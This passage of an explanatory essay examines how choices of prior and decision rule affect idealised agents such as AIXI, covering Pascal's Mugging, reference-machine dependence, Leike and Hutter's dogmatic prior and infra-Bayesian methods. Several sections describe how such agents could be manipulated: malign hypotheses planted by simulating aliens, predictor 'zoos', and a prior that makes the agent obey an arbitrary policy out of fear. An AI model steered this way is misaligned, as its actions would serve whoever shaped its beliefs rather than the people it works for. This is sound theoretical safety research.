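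Matolcsi thinks people made a more serious mistake by asking for a probability when they should have asked for an expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated crises for every real one. Choosing war gains $10^9$ units of value if the crisis is real, because whole star systems depend on it, while giving in gains 1 unit if it is simulated. War then has an expected value of about $10^{-6} \times 10^9 = 1{,}000$ units, compared with about 1 for giving in. So humanity should go to war, even though the Oracle is right that the President will almost certainly be seen to disapprove.

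In Matolcsi's view, the universal prior is relevant only because the universe may be infinite. There could then be infinitely many real crises and infinitely many simulated ones, and one can't say which kind is more common without giving each crisis a weight. The universal prior gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, so a single simulation in a place that is very easy to describe could count for more than many real crises.

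The story shows that an agent can be manipulated from a distance even if it doesn't use the universal prior. But it relies on guesses about how many simulations exist and who runs them, much as Christiano's version relies on guesses about program lengths. One commenter liked this simpler version because it makes clear that no reliable calculation supports either version.

Matolcsi's solution also conflicts with the usual defence against muggers, which is to ignore tiny probabilities. The solution works because the agent takes a one-in-a-million possibility seriously when the stakes are high enough. If she ignored every probability below 1 in 100,000, she would ignore the possibility that the crisis is real and would give in.

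## Is there a neutral prior to start from?

The bit counts in Christiano's argument depend on the language the programs are written in. A hypothesis that takes 690 bits in one language may take 600 or 800 in another, which changes its weight in the universal prior. The universal prior is therefore a family of priors, one for each language, and an agent has to choose among them.

Theorists put this in terms of universal Turing machines, computers that can imitate any other computer given the right program. The reference machine is the one whose program lengths are used to measure the length of a description.

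### How much can the machine matter?

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, compares the programming languages Lisp and Python. You can turn any Lisp program into a Python program by putting a Lisp interpreter, written in Python, in front of it. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, then nothing takes more than 100,000 bits longer to describe in Python than in Lisp. The same trick works in the other direction. So for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ of the usual kind, there is a constant $c$ such that

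$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x$$

This is the invariance theorem, which *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits to Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, working independently. The constant depends on the two machines but not on what you are describing. If something takes a billion bits to describe, an extra 100,000 bits adds only 0.01%. Bédard calls the constant irrelevant for long enough strings.

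*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that adding a constant to a description length multiplies the probability by a constant. A hundred bits, about what a dozen letters of text take up on a computer, changes the probability by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

### One decision instead of a billion predictions

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to decide whether to switch on a new kind of reactor. Two hypotheses fit everything she has observed, one that the reactor will run safely and the other that it will destroy the city.

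| | Machine $U$ | Machine $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of "safe" | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Length of "disaster" | 550 bits | 450 bits |
| Probability of disaster | about 1 in $10^{15}$ | all but about 1 in $10^{15}$ |

The lengths the two machines give one hypothesis differ by only 100 bits, which the invariance theorem allows if $c$ is 100. If switching machines changed the lengths of two hypotheses by 100 bits in opposite directions, the odds between them would change by a factor of about $10^{60}$.

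The same 100 bits would hardly matter to someone who makes many predictions. The length of the true hypothesis limits a predictor's total surprise, so a less suitable machine might add 100 bits to that total. Spread over a billion predictions, that is a ten-millionth of a bit each. The agent with the reactor makes only one prediction, and all 100 bits may apply to it.

The choice of machine also affects the remedies for Pascal's Mugging. A mugger's story could have a probability of $10^{-40}$ on one machine, far below Monton's cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion, and $10^{-10}$ on another, far above it.

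A constant of 100 bits is small by the standards of the theory. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) treats 100 as a reasonable size, and perhaps even $2^{30}$, about a billion. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large.

Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary when the data are shorter than a typical interpreter. He recommends giving the predictor all our scientific knowledge first, so that the data are no longer short. This works well against a machine that happens to favour a theory that past observations contradict. It doesn't help with the reactor, because both hypotheses fit all the past observations, and more observations of that kind don't change the odds.

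His own example of the sunrise shows how this can happen. After $n$ sunrises, the universal prior gives the sun's failure to rise next time a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the description length of the number $n$. For most numbers this is at most about $1/n$, which seems sensible, but it is higher when $n$ has a short description. The predicted chance of failure is therefore higher on day $2^{20}$ than on an ordinary day around that time. Which numbers have short descriptions depends on the machine. Someone could design a machine that describes tomorrow's number in five bits, and its user would then put the chance of the sun failing to rise tomorrow at roughly 1 in 32, however many times it had risen before.

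### Looking for a natural machine

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) calls machines like this "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. On a natural machine, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a gruesome machine it is longer, so someone who uses that machine and has seen ten zeros should expect a one next. Which program is shorter depends on which operations the machine's designer made basic.

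Most people would reject gruesome machines as contrived, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Rathmanner and Hutter show that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a code, a rule for which bit strings represent which simpler machines. They think it is easier to argue that a code is natural than that a machine is, but say this by no means solves the problem.

Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines without anyone having to choose the ranking. He considered a process that moves at random from one machine to another, with shorter interpreters making a move more likely. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, those shares would give the ranking. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that no such fixed shares exist.

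Averaging over all the universal machines doesn't avoid the choice of machine. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that an average of their universal priors is itself the universal prior of some particular machine. You still have to decide how much weight each machine gets, and that decision indirectly chooses a machine.

People could also agree on a prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", a choice people settle on because it stands out. They could still write programs in their favourite languages by adding an interpreter, which a well-chosen machine would keep short. This is a good way to make results comparable, but it gives the agent with the reactor no evidence about whether it will explode.

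*Realism about the external world* (2026) takes the stricter view that a theory based on these priors predicts only what holds for every choice of universal machine. This avoids arbitrary predictions, but it gives the agent no prediction about the reactor, even though she still has to decide whether to switch it on.

### An agent that believes in hell

The choice of machine can do more lasting damage when the agent's own actions determine what it observes. AIXI is an ideal agent of this kind. De Blanc's second theorem applies to it when utility is unbounded, but Leike and Hutter study a version with bounded utility. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It weighs every computable environment by a universal prior, updates on what it has seen, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Later rewards count for less, so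 the total is finite.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. Other agents can still get more reward in some environments, so the guarantee is only as good as the prior.

Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes AIXI follow any policy you like, however foolish, as long as a computer could carry it out. They start from an ordinary universal prior, whose overall predictions they call $\xi$. They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The new prior mixes the two:

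$$\xi' = \frac{1}{2}\,\nu + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ of its old weight, so the new prior rules none of them out and still counts as universal. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior, because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The agent starts out about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. Even if deviating were certain to bring the maximum reward forever under $\xi$, it would be worth only about 0.0099 to the agent. Following the policy is worth its expected reward under $\xi$, because that expectation is the same under $\nu$. If it is 0.3, the agent follows the policy.

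As long as the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so nothing it observes changes its belief, and after a billion steps it is still 99% sure about hell.

For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy predicts every third bit correctly. The agent's average reward is 1/3 per bit, while guessing by coin toss would average 1/2. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI follows the policy anyway.

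Requiring a short interpreter between any acceptable machine and some standard one would not exclude every dogmatic machine. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to specify the policy, so it is short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

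Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the result to collections of environments that don't include the mixture $\xi$. In this version, each environment has a much more probable twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but sends the agent to hell if it deviates.

Bounding utility doesn't prevent any of this, since the rewards never exceed 1. An unlucky choice of machine is enough, whereas a malign hypothesis needs someone inside it who wants to influence the agent. An adversary who could choose the machine could also choose the agent's policy.

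### Which notions of optimality survive?

The dogmatic prior also undermines the usual criteria for calling AIXI a good agent. One is the Legg-Hutter intelligence score, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the score uses the same machine as the agent. But Leike and Hutter show that with a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score uses a different machine. For a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

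A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever machine it uses, but so is every other policy. Any policy and a rival to it must first act differently at some point. Some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after to an agent that follows the original policy at that point, and 0 forever after to one that follows the rival. So no rival does at least as well as the original policy in every environment.

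For an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which all policies are equally good. This machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key for scrambling the agent's actions. All keys are equally likely, so the agent's choices don't change its expected reward. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than $m$ bits.

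They conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine. This holds for an agent that discounts future rewards and considers all computable environments. The proof for the dogmatic prior applies only while the policy's expected reward under $\xi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, because an agent with almost nothing to lose may risk hell. An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, since threats about later rewards can't deter it.

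The results also don't cover an agent that considers only a certain class of environments in which it can always return to any situation it has left. If such an agent also keeps looking far enough ahead, it eventually acts almost optimally. Those environments contain no hell, so the agent is safe from the dogma only because someone ruled out irreversible mistakes in advance.

### Evidence that the agent never collects

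Defenders of a particular prior often say that the choice hardly matters, because its effect fades as evidence accumulates. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins supports them. If two people agree about which events have zero probability, each should be almost certain that their predictions will converge as they see the same evidence. Neth explains that any two universal priors satisfy this condition, because each gives every string of data at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it.

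The dogmatic agent is consistent with the theorem. Its predictions of what it will actually observe and its estimate of how much its own policy earns both become accurate. The agent that gets every third bit right learns that it earns 1/3, but it never learns how much it would earn if it did something else.

A hospital could make the same mistake with a new drug. If the doctors are 99% sure that the drug kills everyone who takes it, they won't prescribe it, and they won't learn anything about it by treating a million patients with the old drug. A single patient who took the new drug and survived would prove them wrong. That test would be easy to run, but given their prior, the doctors expect that it would almost certainly kill the patient.

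Under the leverage penalty, no evidence could convince the mugger's victim. Here, one observation would convince the agent, but it avoids the action that would produce that observation.

An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, that sometimes acts to gain information instead of reward. In the long run, its average performance approaches the best possible, whatever machine it started with. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling as another remedy. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were the real one.

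Exploring is a good idea where mistakes do little harm. But Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the same long-run standard as BayesExp by falling into a trap it can never leave, since even a terrible trap may have a simple best policy. Exploration would correct the dogmatic agent's false belief in hell, but it would also lead a better-informed agent into a hell that exists. The agent needs a reasonable prior to judge which risks are worth taking, and exploration was supposed to remove that need.

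When the agent decides only once, she may have to act before she has enough evidence, even if nothing stops her from collecting it. Suppose the agent with the reactor uses machine $V$, which puts the odds of disaster at $2^{50}$ to 1, and the reactor is in fact safe. If each test favours safety by 2 to 1, she needs 50 tests to reach even odds and about 60 to become 99.9% sure that the reactor is safe. If she has to decide after ten tests, the odds of disaster are still $2^{40}$ to 1. If the only informative test is to switch the reactor on, she gets no evidence before she decides.

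### Neth's dilemma

Even an agent who observes passively and has unlimited time can't simply rely on convergence, because nobody can compute the universal prior. Bédard adapts a paradox to prove that description lengths are uncomputable. Suppose a program could find the description length of any string. A slightly longer program could then search for the first string that takes more than a million bits to describe, and print it. It would need only the first program, some instructions and the number one million, which takes about 41 bits to encode. If the chosen number is large enough compared with the length of the first program, the new program describes the string in fewer bits than the string requires, which is impossible.

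Defenders reply that one can approximate the prior, for example by limiting the time spent searching for short programs. Neth argues that they can't combine this reply with their reply about convergence, because two approximations may never converge.

The argument relies on a construction by Hilary Putnam, which takes any prior that a computer can calculate and builds a sequence of bits that the prior predicts badly. The next bit is always a 1 if the prior gives 1 a probability below one half, and a 0 otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence because it can calculate the prior. Yet the prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

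For a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss, Putnam's sequence consists entirely of zeros. After a million zeros, this prior still gives another zero a probability of 50%. Another computable prior might assign all its probability to that sequence. The two priors differ on which sequences are possible, so the theorem about convergence doesn't apply to them. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved that in such a case, at least one of the priors gives positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement.

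The defender therefore has to choose between the universal priors, which converge but which nobody can use, and usable approximations, for which the difference between a natural and a gruesome machine may last forever. One could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible. Neth answers that these would all rule out some computable pattern in advance, although the universal prior was supposed to be able to learn every such pattern.

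A defender of the uncomputable prior could say that it is what she really believes, and that the approximations are only tools for working out her opinions. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that any physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. That doubt seems right for decisions, because if a computer chooses an agent's actions, its calculations determine what she does, whatever ideal she has in mind.

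Recent work gives approximations a guarantee of a different kind. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on data from one machine and tested on data from another. If its average error in approximating the first machine's ideal predictor is at most $\eta$, then on the second machine's data it does worse than that machine's ideal predictor by at most an amount of the order of

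$$c + 4^c \eta$$

This doesn't grow with the number of predictions, so the choice of machine does limited damage on average. But if $c$ is 100, then $4^c$ is about $10^{60}$, and the guarantee is useless unless $\eta$ is extraordinarily small. The guarantee is also an average over environments, so it doesn't ensure that the predictor will be right about one particular reactor.

The easiest response to the dilemma is to stop claiming that the prior is neutral. Subjective Bayesians, who treat a prior as a statement of someone's own beliefs, never expected everyone to agree. The statistician Leonard Savage thought that some disagreements would remain even among honest people who reason correctly and share what they know. Neth says that the dilemma raises no new problem for this view. But on this view the dogmatic agent has made no mistake, since its beliefs are consistent and it updates them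 properly. Anyone who wants to criticise that agent has to argue that some priors are worse than others for making decisions, and the rules of probability alone don't establish that.

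## What must a method for choosing priors deliver?

Anyone who thinks that the agent that fears hell has a bad prior needs a standard beyond consistency. The failures described so far suggest six requirements:

1. Every action should have a finite expected utility. Under de Blanc's conditions, an agent with unbounded utility can't compare even two ordinary actions.
2. Evidence that the agent can obtain should be able to change its mind. No evidence could convince Pascal's Muggle of the equations for dark energy, and the agent that fears hell never does the one thing that would prove it wrong.
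3. An arbitrary choice of description shouldn't settle a decision. On one reference machine the reactor is almost certainly safe, and on another it almost certainly destroys the city.
4. An adversary shouldn't profit from choosing the claims and evidence that the agent meets. The mugger profits by naming a large number, and the factory owner by dividing a danger into small doses.
5. The agent's model of the world should include the agent. In the constructed example, the malign hypothesis owed its advantage to the agent's failure to consider that she was a predictor.
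6. A real computer should be able to carry out the method. Nobody can compute the universal prior, and two approximations of it may disagree forever.

A method can meet some of these requirements through its decision rule instead of its prior, so it makes sense to judge the two together.

### Telling an adversary from an opportunity

People can usually tell a lottery ticket from an email in which a Nigerian prince asks for an advance fee, but it is hard to formalise how they do it. The online post *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* suggests that a formal version would have three properties:

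- When nobody is hostile, the agent uses the universal prior.
- The agent severely penalises an attack by a less intelligent adversary, and the penalty grows with the difference in intelligence.
- The agent can't tell an attack by a vastly more intelligent adversary from no attack at all.

Using the universal prior when nobody is hostile brings back most of the other problems, because that prior leads to divergent sums even without an adversary. The agent also has to judge whether someone is hostile before she knows which prior to use. Suppose she gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmless and uses the universal prior in that case. This reduces the expected value of his promise only by a factor of 1,000, and he can make up for that by naming a larger number.

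A penalty on weak adversaries seems right for Bostrom's mugger, who is a poor con artist. But if the penalty depends only on how clever he is, a large enough promise will outweigh it, so the penalty must also grow with the promise. The agent also shouldn't reject everything a weak adversary says, because a burglar who shouts that the house is on fire to get everyone out may happen to be right. A dull mugger can also recite a script that a clever one wrote.

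It is realistic to accept that a far cleverer adversary will go unnoticed. An agent who can't detect an adversary can still limit her losses by changing her decision rule rather than her prior, just as a shopkeeper who can't recognise good forgeries can refuse large banknotes. However, accepting undetected adversaries also means accepting malign hypotheses, since their inhabitants may be far cleverer than the predictor and predict perfectly until it matters.

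Yudkowsky's victim pays the mugger even though she gives nearly all the probability to the hypothesis that the mugger is lying. This counts against one commenter's reply that the universal prior already works against adversaries because its hypotheses include plenty of them. The commenter thinks the real problem is that nobody can compute the prior.

The reply also fails when the agent faces an equally capable opponent. The universal prior covers only computable worlds, so an agent who could use it would have to assume that nobody else could. Computable agents have a similar difficulty, which Kosoy and Pathak call the grain of truth problem in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). Suppose Alice and Bob are playing a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may fall outside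 it. If both players use strategies outside the class, each faces an opponent they have ruled out.

### Maximum entropy

Supporters of objective priors want two people with the same information to start from the same probabilities. The best-known method is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the information. Entropy is the average surprise of an outcome:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

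A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits. If you know only that there are three possible outcomes, the method gives each a probability of one third.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, explain maximum entropy through a game in which you announce probabilities and Nature then picks any distribution that fits your information. Your loss is the negative logarithm of the probability you gave to the outcome that occurs. Announcing the maximum-entropy distribution keeps your worst-case expected loss as low as possible.

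This is a good reason to use maximum entropy when the loss is logarithmic, as it is in data compression. For other loss functions, Grünwald and Dawid define a corresponding entropy, and maximising it can give a different distribution.

The mugger example shows how much this matters. Suppose the mugger promises you $R$ units in return for 1 unit, and you have no information about whether he is honest. With the logarithmic loss, the method assigns a probability of 1/2 to his being honest, so you should accept whenever $R > 2$.

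Now measure the loss by regret, meaning how much better you could have done. If you pay a liar, your regret is 1, and if you refuse an honest man, it is $R - 1$. If $p$ is the probability that he is honest, the lower of your two expected regrets is

$$\min\big(1 - p,\; p(R - 1)\big)$$

This is the entropy associated with the decision, and it is highest when $p = 1/R$. A promise of 1,000 units therefore gets a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a promise of a million gets 1 in a million. This looks like the leverage penalty, but it doesn't depend on counting how many people can have influence.

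Maximum entropy also depends on how you describe the possibilities. If you distinguish only honest men from liars, honesty gets a probability of 1/2, but this falls to 1/3 if you divide the liars into greedy and deluded ones. Grünwald and Dawid add that the method can conflict with Bayesian updating, and they take no position on whether anyone should use it.

The method can guarantee finite expected utilities if you include a finite average in the information. Suppose an agent assumes that the average number of people she can affect is 1,000. The maximum-entropy distribution then falls exponentially, and she would need about 11.5 million bits of evidence to believe that she could affect 8 billion people, compared with about 33 bits under the leverage penalty.

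### Favouring fast programs

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior based on the fastest way of describing the data instead of the shortest, as he puts it in *The New AI*. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that gives a string of observations $x$ the prior

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum covers every program $p$ that prints $x$, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes to print $x$. Doubling a program's running time reduces its contribution to the sum as much as adding one bit to its length. The strings that take more than $t$ steps to compute have a total probability of at most $1/t$.

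Filan and colleagues prove that this prior predicts well if a reasonably fast process generates the data. If the process is also deterministic, the number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with the number of observations. A computer can calculate the prior, but the known method takes doubly exponential time. A quantity that grows like $2^{2^n}$ passes $10^{300}$ at $n = 10$, so the prior meets the computability requirement only in theory.

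The speed prior also stops the mugger, but only if the program simulates the lives before it finishes printing the victim's observations. In that case, dividing by the running time cancels the number of lives, because simulating $N$ lives takes at least $N$ steps. The formula doesn't count steps taken after the observations are printed, so a program could print everything the victim ever sees and then simulate 3^^^^3 lives without any penalty. A mugger who promises to save people in another dimension is describing a world of this kind.

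Like the penalty on computing time that Yudkowsky considered, the speed prior favours a painted backdrop over real galaxies. If the galaxies take $10^{50}$ times as many steps to compute, the backdrop gains as much prior probability as if its program were 166 bits shorter. Schmidhuber's original version runs programs in phases, each with more computing time than the last. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he concludes that the universe's history has at most a 50% chance of continuing into the next phase. An agent with this prior would expect a short future even without evidence for one.

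### Putting the agent into its own model

AIXI treats the world like a video game, in which it sees the screen and presses buttons but nothing in the game can change the player. The simplest repair is to have the universal prior predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that this can fail in an environment that only repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the prior never learns the rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct observations falls towards zero.

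These action sequences follow no computable pattern, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose one. Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 also removes the failure in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter prefer an agent with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can use the same device. Such an agent can include others like itself among its hypotheses. A computer can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, but there is no limit on how long this may take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also gives the agent beliefs about whole universes that contain it, so it predicts its own actions and can consider what others believe about it.

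An agent that knows it is a physical predictor is still open to manipulation. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, aliens guess what data a predictor has received, build a huge number of predictors with the same data, and feed them whatever continuation suits the aliens. The original predictor can't tell itself apart from these copies, and most of them are about to see the aliens' message. If it could recognise simulations, the aliens could instead use real planets as "zoos", much like the replicas in Wei Dai's example.

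The predictor could give more weight to planets where decisions affect more of the universe, which would favour the original Earth. But if it assigned high value to a worthless region of space, the aliens could connect their zoos to that region. To prevent this, the predictor would need a correct account of what matters in the universe before it had learned anything about it.

The post also argues that a speed prior probably would not help, because a short and fast program could reason about the aliens abstractly without simulating their galaxy. A commenter objects that the program would still have to work out what the aliens chose to write.

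In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy, a mathematician, blamed malign hypotheses on the complicated rules that connect physics to an agent's observations, such as the pixels of a camera. She proposed describing the world by which programs are running and what they output, without privileging any agent's point of view. She conjectured that agents in the same universe would then agree about whether they were in a simulation, but had not proved this at the time.

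Others would avoid searching through all programs. *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* explores taking the prior from a person's stated beliefs. This would keep out hypotheses that nobody has considered, including true ones.

### Choosing for the worst case

An agent could also use a set of priors instead of one. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, argues that this represents ignorance better than any supposedly neutral prior. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, while someone who knows nothing about the coin can use a set containing every probability from 0 to 1. The agent can then choose the action whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

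Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example in which this helps. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, has two yes-or-no questions and asks Bob one of them. Bob thinks yes and no equally likely for each question. He wins 1.10 dollars if he answers correctly, loses 1 dollar if he doesn't, and may refuse to bet. The bet looks good to him. But he has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions, and otherwise Omega asks one that he will get wrong. His expected result is

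$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1.10 - \frac{3}{4} \times 1 = -0.475$$

Ingrid's set of priors covers every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers she plans to give, she would expect a loss under some prior in the set, so she refuses. Bob could also have refused if he had considered that Omega's choice might depend on his answers.

The same rule has mixed results against a mugger. Suppose the agent's wallet is worth 1 unit, and she thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his word is somewhere between 0 and $10^{-16}$. He either promises her $10^{18}$ units if she pays, or threatens to cost her $10^{18}$ units if she refuses. The table shows the lowest expected utility of each action:

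| Situation | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| He makes a promise | −1 | 0 |
| He makes a threat | −1 | −100 |
| He makes a threat, and someone else may punish payment equally | −101 | −100 |

She refuses the promise, however large, because in the worst case he is lying, but she gives in to the threat because in the worst case he means it. An agent who used a single probability of $10^{-19}$, well within the range, would expect to lose only 0.1 units by refusing and would keep the wallet.

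The last row resembles the many-muggers reply, and has the same weakness, because it works only if the two dangers are almost equally likely.

She can refuse promises of every size only because her range includes zero. If it started at $10^{-20}$ instead, she would hand over her wallet for a promise of more than $10^{20}$ units. But if she updates each prior separately, the zero stays, and she will keep refusing even if the mugger has kept a thousand promises. Hájek and Jackson describe the same dispute about allowing zero in Pascal's Wager. The Wager fails if the range of probabilities for God's existence may include zero, but people who think that one should never rule out a real possibility reply that the range must exclude it.

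### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor developed a broader theory along these lines, called infra-Bayesianism. Its hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) gives the example of the hypothesis that every other bit is a 0, which doesn't specify the remaining bits. The agent assumes the worst about what a hypothesis leaves open, but can still give different hypotheses ordinary probabilities.

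This makes the agent less timid than one that considers the worst case overall. A reply in the comments gives the example of an agent that is 95% sure it is playing an ordinary gambling game, and 5% sure that anything could happen, including a meteor that kills it. Under the second hypothesis the worst case is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can ignore that hypothesis and play the game. This reasoning doesn't apply to a mugger's specific threat, because he says the disaster will happen only if his victim refuses. The theory also assumes bounded utility. Without a bound, the worst case could be infinitely bad for every action.

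The universal prior may leave some probability unassigned, because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more. The probabilities that the next bit is a 0 or a 1 might then add up to only 0.9. One can treat the missing 0.1 as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that treating it as total ignorance is just as natural, and work out what this would mean for expected utility.

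Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested a small infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays 1 unit 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the machine that pays more often also occasionally loses the agent 1,000 units. Regret is how much lower the agent's expected reward is than it could have been if the agent had known which world it was in. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the machine that looks best given their current beliefs.

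| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% to be risky | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% to be risky | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% to be risky | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent is protected from a badly wrong prior, but it gives up a lot of reward when the world is safe. In a safe world it loses 0.4 units each time it chooses the poorer machine, so a regret of 39.6 means it chose that machine 99 times. The experiment shows how the rule behaves in a very small problem, but doesn't establish that a designer could write down a suitable set for a complicated one.

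Finding a good policy can also take too much computation. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), the agent plays slot machines against an adversary, who picks each result's probabilities from a set that the agent has to learn. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient method for one special case. Its total regret, measured against what the agent could guarantee if it knew the set, grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They also show that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists for them. The regret guarantee, like other long-run guarantees, is of little use to someone who decides only once.

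### Minimax regret

Some of this caution comes from ignoring missed gains. Minimax regret takes them into account by choosing the action whose highest possible regret is lowest. In the slot-machine experiment, an agent using this rule would count the 0.4 units it loses each time in a safe world.

But it also makes the mugger's promise attractive again. If the chance that he is honest is between 0 and $10^{-16}$, the agent can lose at most 1 unit of expected utility by paying him, but up to $10^{-16} \times 10^{18} - 1 = 99$ units by refusing. She therefore pays, or, if she may decide at random, pays with 99% probability. A larger promise raises that probability further. The rule fails here even if the set of probabilities she considers includes zero.

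### Choosing a policy in advance

With a set of priors, a plan that looked best beforehand may not look best later. Diffractor and Kosoy give an example in which an agent sees a coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

- In the first environment, it gets 1 unit for naming the side that came up, and otherwise nothing.
- In the second, it gets half a unit if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 unit for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads".

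If the agent always says "tails", it expects 0.5 units in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. If it always names the correct side, it expects 1 unit in the first and 0.25 in the second. If it judges plans by their worst case, it should plan to say "tails" every time.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. Either answer gives 1 unit in one environment and nothing in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". It has forgotten what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps a record of that amount, so the agent sticks to its plan.

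An agent that chooses a policy in advance can also consider all of the factory owner's small doses together, take into account that muggers look for people who pay, and deal with someone who predicts its policy. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, the agent can take only a box that may contain 10 dollars, or take it together with a box that always contains 1 dollar. A predictor puts the 10 dollars in the first box only if it expects the agent to leave the second. The agent correctly leaves the second box when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.

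A policy covers every situation the agent might be in, including some that an adversary creates. In her AXRP interview, Kosoy points out that someone could simulate the agent with false memories. If the agent has to plan for those simulations, it can never rely on its memory, and so can't learn anything with certainty. Her solution is for the agent to take responsibility only for copies whose memories form a continuous history, in which every remembered action is one it would have taken.

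None of this supplies the probabilities that the agent uses to compare policies. If a malign hypothesis has 99.9% of the probability, the agent will choose a policy that suits the inhabitants of the world that hypothesis describes. De Blanc's second theorem also covers whole policies, so choosing a policy in advance doesn't make the sums converge.

### Comparing the candidates

The table compares the candidates for an agent with unbounded utility. A bound on utility would make expected utility finite in every row.

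| Candidate | Finite expected utility | Open to evidence | Independent of description | Resists adversaries | Includes the agent | Computable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | no | yes, if the agent collects it | no | no | no | no |
| Universal prior with leverage penalty | yes | not about vast influence | no | partly | partly | no |
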